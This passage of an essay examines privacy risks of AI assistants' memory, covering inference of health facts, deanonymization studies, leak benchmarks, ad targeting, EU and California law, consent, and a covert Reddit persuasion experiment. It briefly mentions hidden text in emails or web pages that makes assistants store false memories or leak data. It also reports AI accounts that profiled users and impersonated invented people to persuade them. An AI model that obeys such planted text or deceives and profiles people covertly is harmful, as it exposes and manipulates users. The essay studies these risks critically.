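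The theory depends on shared norms, and there may not be many yet for talking to chatbots. Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users in 2025 which flows of information they found appropriate. According to the summary in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), people cared mainly about consent and anonymity, and whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company made little difference. Short invented scenarios may hide distinctions that people would make about their own health information, but the result still fits poorly with a theory in which the recipient should matter.

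### Facts the user never disclosed

An assistant could work out that Doreen has had a clot even if she never mentions it, for example if she asks for an aisle seat one week and whether she can drink wine with a blood thinner the next. Inference is a separate harm because she never decides to share the sensitive fact, and keeping quiet about it no longer protects her. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) pointed out that a model can make such inferences from patterns in other people's data, without any private data about the person concerned.

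In experiments published in 2024, language models read the comments of real Reddit users and inferred attributes such as location, income and sex. The best accuracy was 85% on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. The models did the work for about 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time that people needed. The low cost matters as much as the accuracy, because it lets a company make inferences about all its customers that once required a patient investigator for each person.

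People are bad at judging what a model can infer from short texts. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans asked to do this did only a little better than chance.

A model that can browse the web can find the text itself. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the usernames of 1,384 real people on X, formerly Twitter, who had described themselves in an earlier survey. The models looked up the accounts and guessed each person's age group, gender, social class and politics. Every accuracy score was above 50% except one model's score for politics.

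That is an easy standard to meet for most of these attributes. "Adult" covered everyone from 25 to 64 and the median participant was 33, so a program that always answered "adult" would have been right for most people. The categories for class and politics also merged the middle three of five answers. It may be more worrying that the models never refused. In a smaller test with invented accounts, they even classified accounts that X had suspended, where only a name and a picture were visible.

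Staufer and Morehouse tested how much a model associates with a name alone. Of the 458 European Union residents they studied, 155 answered questions about what they expected and 303 tried a tool that tests GPT-4o on the user's own name. Participants chose from 50 attributes and said whether the model's guesses were right. GPT-4o's top guess was right 45% of the time.

| Attribute | Correct guesses |
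|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% |
| Eye colour | 72% |
| Place of birth | 38% |
| Occupation | 7% |
| Date of birth | 4% |
| Medical condition | 0 of 9 people |
| Phone number | 0 of 4 people |

A model can get much of this right without knowing anything about the person. A first name usually indicates someone's sex, and most people are heterosexual. GPT-4o also correctly answered how many people the participant had killed in 7 of 8 cases, where the correct answer was presumably zero. Staufer and Morehouse reply that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which a model that always guessed brown would miss. But some of these groups were tiny. The tool also gave the model the first two characters of possible answers, including the true one, and had it complete them, which could help it reach "blue".

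The study therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4o had memorized private facts linked to ordinary people's names. Participants did not seem alarmed, and considered only 4% of the outputs privacy violations. Yet 72% wanted language models to erase or correct personal data the models generate about them.

Someone who talks to an assistant for months reveals far more than their name. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) used a model to infer details about participants' health, personality, routines and relationships from up to 100 of each person's recent ChatGPT conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks that arise across separate sessions, as with Doreen's aisle seat and her blood thinner. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in agents with memory. This fits the five-day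 trial, in which memory led people to share personal details faster.

### From an anonymous conversation to a name

Companies often say that they remove names before they share or study conversations. The rest of the text may still identify the person.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed the direct identifiers and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users had not been trying to hide their identities, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

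Researchers can rarely check a model's guess about who is speaking in a truly anonymous conversation, so Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews about using AI at work. Each was based on a real person who had invited questions on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. Human judges could not tell a sample of these interviews from real ones. The five strongest of 15 model set-ups each named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models with downloadable weights could name 15% to 28% without searching the web.

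An attacker can also tell which answers to trust, because six of the set-ups with web search were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence. Masking names, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that were identifiable before masking, at least one model still named 85% of the people. An instruction to respect privacy reduced accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

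Everyone in this test had a public presence on the web. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is a minimum, since nobody knows the true identities. Still, a school kitchen manager with no web page is probably harder to identify than most people.

### Can an assistant keep a fact in its place?

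Researchers test contextual integrity by giving an assistant a memory full of facts about a user and asking it to write to someone on the user's behalf. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts. The model being tested carries out about 45 tasks for each person, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. GPT-5 labelled whether sharing each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task, while playing people who cared a lot, somewhat or hardly at all about privacy. The researchers kept only the pairs of fact and task on which all three agreed.

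Each model wrote five replies per task. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in any of the five replies to a task where it did not belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These figures are totals over many messages, not the chance that any one message contains a leak. With a single task and a single reply, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts. After 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6%, or 25.1% with five replies to each task. Small risks add up over many messages. If each message has a 1% chance of revealing the clot, 40 messages have a 33% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). GPT-5 also decided what counted as a leak, which may have improved its own score.

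The models often identified the relevant area of life but not the relevant details within it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Telling models to be careful about privacy made them share either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. A year after CIMemories, *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with GPT-5.6 Luna on 729 writing tasks. It varied the memory system, the software that stores and retrieves facts for the model. The last column gives the share of messages that were both helpful and free of leaks.

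| Memory system | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 34% | 33% |
| Everything placed in the context window | 69% | 95% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Letta | 62% | 76% | 23% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 72% | 95% | 27% |
| MilaMem | 58% | 75% | 31% |
| MilaMem with a filter | 32% | 70% | 46% |

An assistant with no memory did better on the last measure than every memory system without a filter. The filter is a second language model that checks each retrieved fact and withholds sensitive ones unless the task clearly needs them. It nearly halved the leaks and lowered helpfulness by about five points. This suggests that it is worthwhile to separate the decision to share from completing the task. About a third of the messages still contained something they should not have.

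The benchmark used invented people and tasks, ran each system once in one configuration, and switched off the model's extended reasoning, which may have made the model less careful. Its scores can't be compared with those of CIMemories, which counts leaks per fact over many messages. Neither benchmark tested the complete memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

In *PrivacyBench* (2025), assistants without safeguards leaked secrets in 15.8% of conversations. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) covers cases where nothing reaches a third party, but the assistant raises a painful subject that the user's harmless request did not call for. Fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can also make it indiscreet. In an example from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), such a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

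### Advertisers

ChatGPT now shows advertisements on its Free and Go plans. It reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, and that advertisers then compete in an auction.

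Reports differ on whether ChatGPT uses past conversations to choose advertisements. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that it uses the current topic, not past chats or memories. On the same day, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's European privacy policy describes two kinds of advertising. Generic advertisements use the current chat, the user's location, the time and the type of device. Personalised ones also use earlier chats and need the user's consent. The two accounts may describe different settings. Teixeira (2026) reported in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* that ChatGPT also uses chat history for advertising in Brazil.

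OpenAI told Teixeira's newspaper that it does not share personal data with advertisers, but an advertiser can still learn about a user from a click. If a firm pays to advertise compression stockings in conversations about blood clots, anyone who reaches its site through that advertisement has probably had such a conversation. If Doreen then buys a pair, the firm also learns her name and address.

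Advertisers can also target people whose contact details they already have. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) summarises tests by the news site 404 Media, which found that a business can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs for OpenAI to match with ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before it can be used to target ads. That minimum prevents an advertiser from targeting a single person, but still allows ads aimed at the customers of a large pharmacy chain.

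Users can't count on companies' advertising rules staying the same. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its rules on health and finance advertisements four times between March and August 2026 and now allows some of these advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that, from that December, it would use conversations with its AI to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, except conversations about health, religion or politics. It is unclear whether such an exclusion would cover a conversation about flights that mentions a blood clot once.

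### The provider, connected apps, courts and intruders

The provider holds Doreen's stored profile and the conversations it was built from, and the provider's rules determine which employees may read them and whether it trains new models on them. Connected apps spread the information further. When the assistant messages the airline's booking system about her clot, the airline has its own copy, and deleting the note from the assistant's memory won't remove it.

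Courts can order a provider to keep or hand over conversations even when the users are not parties to the case, as in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In January 2026 the court upheld another order, which required OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The lawyers have to keep them confidential, which may protect users better than removing names does, given what Wen and Li found.

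A user's own lawsuit could expose much more. If Doreen got another clot on the flight and sued the airline, its lawyers could ask for the conversation in which she mentioned the first one. A court might reasonably grant the request, since the earlier clot is relevant to her claim. Under contextual integrity, a flow of information can be appropriate even if the person dislikes it.

An intruder who gets into a user's account can ask the assistant to list what it has stored, instead of reading through years of chats. Attackers can also hide text in emails or web pages that makes an assistant remember something false or send out something private.

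### People who never used the assistant

Alan's sister's profile records that he has Parkinson's disease. He has no settings page for it and may not know the note exists. Many of the donated ChatGPT accounts also held notes about people other than the account holder.

Doreen had good reason to mention Alan's illness, and telling her assistant so that it can plan a visit may be within family norms. The trouble starts when the information is passed on, because only Doreen can correct or delete it. Protections that depend on the user's wishes also fail Alan, because if Doreen consents to personalised advertising, her consent covers the chats about him too. His illness is also evidence about her own health, since people whose brother has Parkinson's disease have a somewhat higher risk of getting it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* calls it a collective privacy problem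 when some people's disclosures expose others.

A model's weights can also contain information about people mentioned in its training text. Staufer and Morehouse note that memory settings have no effect on this. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, argues that anyone who wants to remove such data must first find out which facts the model associates with the person. He adds that models tend to blur together people who seldom appear in the training text. His sister's profile is therefore probably a greater risk to Alan than the model's weights.

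### Local storage, separate memories and deletion

Doreen could keep her profile on her own phone. The provider would then have no stored copy to lose, analyse for advertising or produce in court. But if the language model runs on the provider's computers, the phone still has to send the provider the relevant notes with each request. If the model runs on the phone too, the notes don't have to be sent, but Craig can still pick up the phone, a court can still order Doreen to produce its contents, and the assistant can still write about her clot on the leave form.

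Separating an assistant's memories by domain would prevent some of these mistakes. If the assistant saved the clot under travel and opens only her work memory to fill in the leave form, it can't mention the clot. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues test this approach in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* by sorting the same memories into fixed domains, domains the system creates as needed, or a two-level tree. Sorting can't help when the inappropriate detail belongs to the domain the task requires, as with GPT-5's letters to the financial aid office. Many facts also belong in two domains. The clot concerns both health and travel, and if the assistant files it only under health, it may book her a window seat.

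Deletion, if it works, removes a fact from every future message. Goel and colleagues had users ask an assistant in ordinary language to forget something, and counted a success only if the assistant knew the fact before the request and no longer revealed it afterwards. MilaMem, the best system, succeeded on 47 of 100 requests and Letta on 19. The other three succeeded on none, partly because the test gave them no way to act on such a request. No system carried out more than 4% of corrections, which also required updating any other facts that depended on the changed one.

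A delete button on a settings page may well be more reliable than a request in a chat. But the user has to find the entry first, and asking the assistant is not a dependable way to find it. When Goel and colleagues had users ask what the memory held on a subject, the best system scored 84% for complete and accurate answers. Deletion may also only hide the fact. MilaMem, for example, stops retrieving a deleted fact but keeps it in a log of everything it has received.

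It may be safer not to store the fact at all. MilaMem was given the rule "Do not retain the user's health information" and similar rules for eleven other subjects. It kept at most 16% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost 16% of the permitted ones. If the assistant didn't store the fact, Doreen would have to mention her clot each time she booked a flight. The assistant would still read about it, and so could the provider if the model ran on the provider's computers.

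## What would count as consent to being profiled by an assistant?

Suppose Doreen's assistant has inferred her blood clot from her questions about aisle seats and about wine and blood thinners, and saved a note of it. When she set up her account, a screen said that the assistant could remember details from her chats to give better answers, and she pressed "Continue". She agreed to something, but it is doubtful that this included an inference about her health.

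### Four conditions of valid consent

In medical and research ethics, a person's "yes" generally counts as consent only if they have the relevant information, understand it, are free to refuse, and can withdraw later.

The first condition is hard for an assistant to meet because nobody, including its provider, can list in advance what it will infer. A surgeon can name the main risks of an operation, but the provider can only warn Doreen that the assistant may draw conclusions from whatever she types, which is true but gives her very little information.

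People who give blood to a biobank, a store of samples for medical research, face a similar problem, since they agree to studies that no one has designed yet. They can reasonably do this because the biobank limits what the samples can be used for and a committee reviews each study. In the same way, Doreen could allow conclusions about travel and food, refuse any about health and money, and rule out advertising. The assistant could also ask her when it reaches a sensitive conclusion: "You may have had a blood clot. Should I remember that?" This would give her the information that the first screen couldn't. But if it asked about every conclusion, she would soon press "yes" without reading.

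People often agree to terms they haven't understood. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network, and 98% missed clauses that let it share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment. In a 2023 report from the Annenberg School for Communication, 77% of about 2,000 American adults got nine or fewer of 17 true-or-false questions right about what companies may do with their data. Neither study concerned AI assistants. Understanding is probably even harder there, given how poorly people in Wang and Feamster's study judged what a model could infer.

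Doreen is fairly free to refuse a stored profile, since she can switch memory off and keep using the assistant. She would be less free if her employer required her to use an assistant and keep memory on. The only way she can refuse the estimate of her that forms in the model's activations is to not use the model.

Withdrawing consent takes more effort than giving it, because an assistant can keep a conclusion after the evidence for it is deleted. Doreen might delete the chat about wine, but the assistant might still have the note about the clot. A system that links each conclusion to its evidence, like the one Shaikh and colleagues built, could at least find the notes that depended on a deleted chat.

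The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2019 that consent works best when requests are rare, the possible harm is easy to imagine, and people have good reason to take each request seriously. Consent to surgery fits this description. A request to turn on an assistant's memory may also be rare, but few people who agree to it imagine the assistant later mentioning a blood clot in a leave form.

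### Profiling under the GDPR

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, preferences or behaviour. An assistant that notes "avoids overnight flights" and uses the note to choose flights is clearly profiling the user. The definition does not require a written record, so it might also cover an estimate held only in a model's activations, but this is less certain because the provider may not have intended to evaluate the user.

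A company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. If the company relies on consent, the person must give that consent freely, for a specific purpose and through a clear action, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so a provider that switches memory on by default cannot rely on consent. It would have to argue that memory is necessary for the service the user asked for, or that it has a legitimate interest in keeping the profile that the user's interests do not override.

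Necessity is hard to show for a feature that users can switch off. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that personalised content was necessary for a social network. It also held that Meta could not use its legitimate interests to justify personalised advertising without consent. Remembering that a user prefers direct flights is easier to defend than personalised advertising, because it mainly benefits the user, who would probably expect it.

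The rule is stricter for sensitive data, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer assistant the most obvious exception is explicit consent. Doreen could consent to the processing of data about her own clot, but not about Alan's Parkinson's disease.

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that this rule covers sensitive facts that data reveal only indirectly. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and an official commission would have published part of the declaration online, including his partner's name. Because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from the name, the Court found that publishing it would count as processing sensitive data.

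By the same reasoning, an aisle seat and a question about blood thinners could together be health data. The Meta ruling went further and held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. This protects a user whom the assistant wrongly classifies as ill. It also means that almost any long chat history contains sensitive data, since people mention pills, churches and elections in passing. A single request for explicit consent to all of it would be lawful only if it were specific, but nobody can list the inferences.

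### Seeing, correcting and objecting to an inference

In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. Users' right to a copy of their data should therefore cover an assistant's conclusions about them as well as their own words. It should also cover parts of a profile that the summary on the settings page leaves out.

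Correcting an inference can be harder than seeing it. A record that Doreen has had a blood clot is either true or false, but a prediction that she is 70% likely to accept an upgrade may be sound for people like her even if she refuses every upgrade. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law gives people less control over inferences than over data they supply themselves. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require companies to show beforehand why the data are an acceptable basis for a high-risk inference and how reliable the method is. Someone would then examine such an inference about Doreen without her having to discover it first.

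If a provider relies on its legitimate interests, the user can also object, and the provider must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the user objects to direct marketing, the provider must always stop it and any profiling connected with it. Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so Doreen has similar rights in Hull. British courts don't have to follow the Court's 2022 and 2023 rulings, however.

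### Where the EU's amendments stand

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that, under the proposed definition of personal data, information would not count as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected to two other changes, which would have given companies more freedom to make important decisions about people entirely by automated means and allowed them to refuse, delay or charge for data requests they considered abusive. The second change could affect research as well as individual users, since Dash and colleagues obtained ChatGPT's notes through data requests.

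National governments have since resisted much of this. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that a first compromise among the member states had removed the new definition and the change to automated decisions. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed its position on 21 October. It keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and adds rules on using sensitive data to train AI models. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), companies could also train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, but people would keep the right to object.

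None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before final negotiations can start, and Rudl expected that in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice dated 7 December 2026 from the Swedish business organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that disagreements within the centre-right EPP, the Parliament's largest group, have paused the talks.

The Council's changes would also matter more for training models than for keeping profiles. A company that trains on millions of chats can try to filter out sensitive details and still achieve its purpose, but an assistant can't keep a record of Doreen's clot without storing that detail and linking it to her.

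### California's treatment of inferences

California's consumer privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose these inferences on request, even if they generated them internally from public information. They do not have to reveal trade secrets about how they made the inferences.

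However, the law mostly gives people ways to object afterwards, where the GDPR requires a legal basis first.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Are inferences covered? | Yes, if they relate to an identifiable person | Yes, if they help create a profile |
| What does a company need before profiling an adult? | A legal basis | Usually only to give notice |
| What about sensitive data? | Prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent | People can limit some uses |
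| Can people see inferences? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people have data deleted? | Yes, on several grounds | Yes, if the company collected the data from them |

The last row leaves a gap, because a company may argue that it produced an inference itself rather than collecting it from the user. The right to limit uses of sensitive information also excludes information that a company does not use to infer characteristics about someone. The company's purpose therefore matters under California law, whereas the Court of Justice held in the Meta case that it did not matter under EU law.

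New rules have added little on consent to profiling. California's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. From January 2027, they will require companies to give notice and a way to opt out when automated systems make significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. Choosing which flights to show Doreen would not normally count as a significant decision. A separate Californian law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it is human. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide, but the law does not require them to get permission before building a profile of a lonely user.

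### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to profile some of these people and tried to persuade them, without asking for anyone's consent.

According to the team's unsigned summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a program randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models were given only the post. In the personalised one, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's latest posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third, a model fine-tuned on successful comments imitated the forum's style. In all three, the system drafted 16 replies, picked one through a knockout contest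 judged by a language model, and posted it from an account that appeared to belong to a person. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling instructions given to the model. They included a list of clues to look for, such as first jobs, regional slang and the forums a person visited, and a false statement that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

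The accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with inferred personal details | 18.0% |
| AI with only the post | 16.8% |
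| AI imitating the forum's style | 9.0% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% |

These results cover 478 of the 1,061 posts that received an AI comment, because the rest had disappeared from the forum. With about 160 posts in each treatment, the 1.2-point difference between personalised and generic replies has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The secret profiling therefore had no detectable benefit, which fits the small effects of personalisation in other experiments. The AI's large lead over human users is also hard to interpret, because some of its accounts drew on experiences no AI has had.

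After finishing the study, the researchers told the forum's moderators about it, and the moderators told members in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people beforehand would have made the study impossible. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to block publication. The university replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were "minimal" and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

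Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

According to the research team's summary, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university also told Swissinfo that it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment.

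The review may not have covered the profiling. The moderators wrote that the ethics committee had considered a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to arguments based on inferred traits without consulting the committee again. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling concerned her, but that she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. The ethics committee now plans stricter reviews and says it will consult online communities before such experiments.

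Some research needs deception because people behave differently when they know what it is testing. Even then, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose work on misinformation Swissinfo describes, hold that researchers should tell people at the outset that they are taking part in a study and get explicit consent to use their data. The Zurich team could have asked volunteers to accept that, at some point over several months, an AI might read their old posts and reply to them. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, making the persuasion results less realistic, but that would not have justified inferring the ethnicity and politics of people who had refused or had never been asked.

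The experiment also shows that people can publish information without consenting to what is inferred from it. Forum members chose to publish their comments and might expect a stranger to read one, but they had less reason to expect software to read a hundred, work out their politics, and use the result to argue with them an hour later.

### Memory on or off by default

Doreen knows that she is talking to an AI and can find its memory setting, so she is better informed than the people on Reddit. But she may never open the settings page, in which case the default applies. ChatGPT created 96% of the notes in Dash and colleagues' sample without an explicit request.

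Defaults can have a very large effect on privacy choices. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues reported experiments on cookie notices with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated that if notices asked about each purpose separately and left every box unticked, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would agree to everything. Cookies mostly benefit the website and its advertisers, so more people would probably switch on an assistant's memory if it helped them. Even so, when memory is on by default, the number of people who leave it on is poor evidence of how many want it.

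The argument for having memory on by default is that many people who would like it would otherwise go without. Suppose 60 of every 100 users would want memory if they thought about it, and only one in ten of those who start with the wrong setting change it. If memory is on by default, 4 of the 40 who don't want it switch it off, and 36 keep a profile they would rather not have. If it is off, 6 of the 60 who want it switch it on, and 54 go without. Fewer people end up with the wrong setting when memory is on by default, so opt-in is better only if an unwanted profile is more than one and a half times as bad as missing memory.

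Mistakes under opt-in are more common in this example, but they are also easier to discover and undo. Someone who wants the assistant to remember her but hasn't turned memory on notices each time she has to repeat herself, and can then look for the setting. Someone with an unwanted profile may notice only when a fact turns up in the wrong place, and switching memory off at that point won't undo the disclosure.

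A provider can set different defaults for different kinds of information, as Anthropic does by keeping most sensitive topics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in. Doreen's assistant could then remember from the start that she dislikes overnight flights, but ask before recording anything about her health. For this to work, the software must recognise what is sensitive, which after C-184/20 includes facts that look harmless but together reveal a clot. Alternatively, the provider could set no default and make every new user choose. That choice would be more deliberate, but new users have not yet seen what the assistant will infer, so it would make sense to ask them again after a month and show them some of the entries.

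### A duty of loyalty

Even when the choice is well designed, Doreen has to predict how a company might use conclusions it hasn't yet drawn about her. But she can tell her doctor her symptoms without first negotiating what he may deduce from them, because the law and the rules of his profession forbid him to use what he learns against her.

In 2016 the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin proposed that some digital companies should owe their users similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of a person who depends on them. Balkin argued that online companies resemble fiduciaries because they know far more about their users than their users know about them, and encourage those users to trust them. The companies' duties would be narrower than a doctor's, but they would have to protect users' data, take reasonable care and not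 betray users' trust. In an article with Jonathan Zittrain, he gave an example of such a betrayal, in which a map app sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for it, but presents the route as the best one.

In 2021 Richards and Hartzog developed the idea into a duty of loyalty. It would bar a company that people trust with their data from designing its product or using the data in ways that conflict with their best interests. Consent would not excuse a breach, so it would matter less whether Doreen had read and understood the first screen. The travel agency's assistant could still recommend a flight that earned the agency £40 more, but not for that reason. The duty could also cover betrayals too small to fall under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation.

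Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe duties to shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling targeted advertising, what is good for its shareholders will often be bad for its users. Khan and Pozen therefore thought the comparison with doctors was misleading, since a doctor's ordinary business does not depend on working against the patient. They also feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as restricting targeted advertising or breaking the companies up.

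Balkin replied in 2020 that duties to shareholders have never allowed directors to break the law. A factory has to obey pollution limits even when they reduce its profits, and a technology company would likewise have to obey a duty to its users. This answers the point about Delaware law, but not the one about business models. A duty of loyalty might change very little if it still allowed most targeted advertising. If it ruled most of it out, lawmakers would do better to prohibit that advertising openly than to leave judges to work this out case by case.

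The objection is stronger against some assistants than others. A provider funded by subscriptions has fewer reasons to work against Doreen than one that sells advertising, although it still gains if she finds it hard to leave. People also ask assistants for advice and let them act on their behalf, which is closer to how they use a lawyer than how they use a social network. The comparison with professionals may therefore fit assistants better than it fits the companies Khan and Pozen were criticising.

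Loyalty cannot fully replace consent, because a company can act in someone's interests and still do something she has not agreed to. A loyal assistant might have good reason to learn as much about Doreen as possible, as a doctor does, and to record her clot because it could matter in an emergency. She may still not want it to do so. A duty of loyalty also doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow the wish to stop smoking that she had in March or her wish for a cigarette tonight. If she has told it in advance which to follow, her consent is a better guide than its own view of her interests.

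## May a person be simulated without agreeing to it?

Doreen told her assistant that her brother Alan has Parkinson's disease. It saved this in a note, which she can correct if it is wrong. One evening she asks the assistant to reply as Alan would, and types, "Are you frightened?" The assistant gives an answer that Alan never gave, and he might have refused to answer.

Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, distinguishes between observing a person, drawing conclusions about them, and building a stand-in to talk to while they are absent and perhaps unaware. In his main example, from *Star Trek*, an engineer uses the technical records of a colleague he has never met to simulate her and get help with an engineering problem. He was entitled to read the records, but he becomes emotionally attached to the simulation, which responds to him in ways the real woman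 never chose.

Young proposes a right not to be simulated, under which others would normally need permission to create or use an interactive stand-in for a particular person. The right would not rule out all fiction or impersonation. One reason to treat simulation separately from profiling is that a simulation answers whatever anyone asks, so nobody can check its answers in advance, whereas the subject of a profile could read and dispute the limited number of statements in it.

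The case for requiring permission is stronger for some uses than for others. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging each use in context, by the harm it could do and whether its purpose justifies the risk.

### Research participants

The 1,052 Americans in Park and colleagues' study agreed to let the researchers simulate them. The team worked on the consent procedure with its university's ethics board for more than six months, because a two-hour life story is hard to anonymise. The team replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but warned them that personal details might still be exposed. It also told them that the models would be used to predict how they might behave or answer survey questions, that other academics might use the models, and that future AI might infer more from the same interview. Participants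 can withdraw at any time, and the team promised that for 25 years it would honour requests to remove data as far as it could.

In the 2024 version, the researchers planned to let anyone see combined answers to fixed questions and to let academics apply to ask individual simulations new questions. Access is narrower in the 2026 version. The code, questionnaires and combined results are public, and academics can apply for each participant's survey answers, without names, and the simulations' answers to the same questions. The team has not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them. Participants consented only to academic research, so Simile, the company that three of the researchers founded, cannot use their data.

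Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reports that the team set up a log where participants could see how others were using their simulations. Park compared a simulation to genomic data and said it should belong to the person it represents.

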